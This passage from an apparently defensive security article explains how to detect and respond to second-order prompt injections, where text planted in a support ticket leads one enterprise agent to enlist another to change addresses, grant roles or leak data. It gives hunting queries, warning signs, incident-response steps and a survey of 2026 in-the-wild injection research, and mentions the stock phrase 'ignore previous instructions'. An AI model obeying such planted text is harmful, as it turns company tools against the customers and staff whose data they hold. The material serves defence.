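CloudAppEvents
| where ActionType == "InvokeAgent" and Timestamp > ago(7d)
| extend e = parse_json(RawEventData)
| extend Caller = tostring(e.AgentId), Called = tostring(e.TargetAgentId)
| where Caller in (readers) and Called in (actors)
| project Timestamp, Caller, Called, Run = tostring(e.ConversationId)
```

This finds only direct calls. If an orchestrator passes the request along, the caller is the orchestrator, and the analyst has to look for runs that involved both kinds of agent.

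Companies that set up their monitoring before July 2026 should check that it still works. Since 1 July, Microsoft has required an Agent 365 licence to search agents' activity and receive its alerts about them. Existing blocking rules in Agent 365 were due to stop working the same day unless customers redefined them. Saved queries that used the old inventory table also needed rewriting for its replacement.

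ServiceNow's AI Agent Studio has an activity page that shows each run of an agent or workflow. Since Patch 4 of the Zurich release, administrators can also set thresholds for unexpected behaviour and receive an email when an agent crosses one. A separate kill switch turns off an agent that keeps starting on the same record, mainly to stop it from using up paid capacity. The alerts and the kill switch are suited to agents that go wrong repeatedly, so they will probably miss a second-order injection that does its damage in a single run.

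ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance* (2026), a September overview of the Brazil release, recommends using the company's AI Control Tower and activity logs to track what agents do, what data they access and when. This covers much of the list above, but the overview doesn't mention tracking who wrote the data, so an administrator would have to look up each record's author separately.

### Warning signs and their false alarms

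No single sign identifies a second-order injection, and each of these also occurs in normal work.

| Sign | Common false alarm |
|---|---|
| A tool runs that the request didn't call for, such as an edit during a summary | Open-ended requests, such as "deal with anything outstanding" |
| Data moves into a record that people with less access can read | Staff quote an internal note in a reply to a customer |
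| An agent calls another for the first time | A new agent, or a model upgrade that changes which agent the orchestrator picks |
| An outsider's text names someone else's ticket or account | A customer with two accounts, or one who refers to a colleague's ticket |
| An agent emails an address that isn't in the company's records | A new customer |

The signs are more useful in combination because fewer legitimate runs show two at once. Suppose a company's agents complete 2,000 legitimate runs a day, of which 2% use an unexpected tool and 1% move data to a wider audience. Separate alarms for the two signs would produce 40 and 20 false alarms a day. If the signs were independent, both would appear in the same run only 0.4 times a day, or twice in a working week. They probably aren't independent, so the real number would be higher, but still far below 40.

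Waiting for two signs would miss some attacks, though. If an agent granted someone an admin role while summarizing a ticket, no data would move, so only the first sign would appear. One sign should be enough when the action is that serious.

A decoy produces fewer false alarms. The company creates a restricted ticket that no real job needs and sends an alert whenever an agent opens it. This catches only attacks that reach that ticket. However, the attacker in Costello's example chose a ticket by its number, and someone trying several numbers might well hit the decoy.

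### What to do after an attack

**The first step is to stop the acting agent.** Administrators can deactivate it in ServiceNow or quarantine it in Copilot Studio. Locking the manager's account instead would shut out an innocent person and leave the agent available to the next user. The company should also disable any schedule or trigger that could make an agent read the planted text again. If the attacker has gained an account or a role, the company has to disable that account at the same time, because the attacker no longer needs the agents.

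**2. Investigators should preserve the logs.** Copilot Studio writes a transcript about 30 minutes after a conversation becomes inactive, so a copy made sooner could miss the attack. It keeps transcripts for 30 days by default. Transcripts leave out answers based on sensitive SharePoint documents, and those documents may be what the attacker wanted. Investigators should also save the planted ticket, its full edit history and the settings of every agent involved before anyone changes them.

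**3. Find and remove every copy of the planted text.** The search starts with every run that read the ticket and covers everything those runs wrote: summaries, account notes, emails, chat messages and the agents' stored memories. The output of any other agent that read one of these needs checking too, and so on until nothing new turns up. A search for the attacker's exact words will miss a paraphrase, so searching for details that a summary would keep, such as B's account number or the new address, works better.

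People should search for the planted text with ordinary search tools, because an agent sent to find it might obey it. They should also keep the text out of the incident ticket, because pasting it there as evidence plants it again in a table that the company's agents read. It is safer to keep the evidence in a file store that no agent can open.

**4. Undo the changes.** The company should first reverse any role changes and remove any accounts, keys or agents the attacker created with those roles. It can then restore addresses and other fields from the old values in the log. Restoring the whole database from a backup would erase other people's work, and would bring back the planted text if the backup was made after the ticket. A leak can't be undone, so the company has to work out whose data was leaked and whom it must tell.

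The fifth step is to close the route the attack used. Blocking customer A isn't enough, because anyone else can file the same ticket and A's account may have been stolen. The wholesale firm would add a rule to its address-change tool. In Copilot Studio, the quickest fix may be to turn off the setting that lets other agents connect to an agent. The acting agent should stay off until the fix has passed its tests.

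### What real attackers did in 2026

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 indirect prompt injections on 11,700 public pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. A few templates accounted for most of them. Some injections tried to damage reputations or disrupt AI systems, while others were site owners' attempts to detect bots or protect their content. The targets included customer support agents. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

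Few of these injections would have worked. In 5,200 tests on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. Compliance was lower when the input kept the page's structure. Google also found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts to manipulate search results, according to a summary on daily.dev, although malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

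Security companies have concentrated on the malicious cases. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes text on live sites meant to commit fraud, destroy data or steal secret keys. OffSeq's *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild*, a summary of research by Unit 42, reports the first observed case of text written to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler found sites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. These reports show that attackers are trying, but give much less evidence of how often they succeed.

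Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which a real attacker's planted text made one agent enlist another. That is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because researchers can search public web pages but not companies' tickets and customer records, where a second-order injection would be. Forcepoint also looked for stock phrases, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, which Costello's text on ServiceNow didn't depend on. On the other hand, attackers may not have needed a second agent while so many single agents could both read strangers' text and send data out.

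The closest known attempts arrived by email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security firm Barracuda had found real phishing messages with hidden instructions for AI assistants. The messages targeted the same mailboxes that companies now let their agents read.
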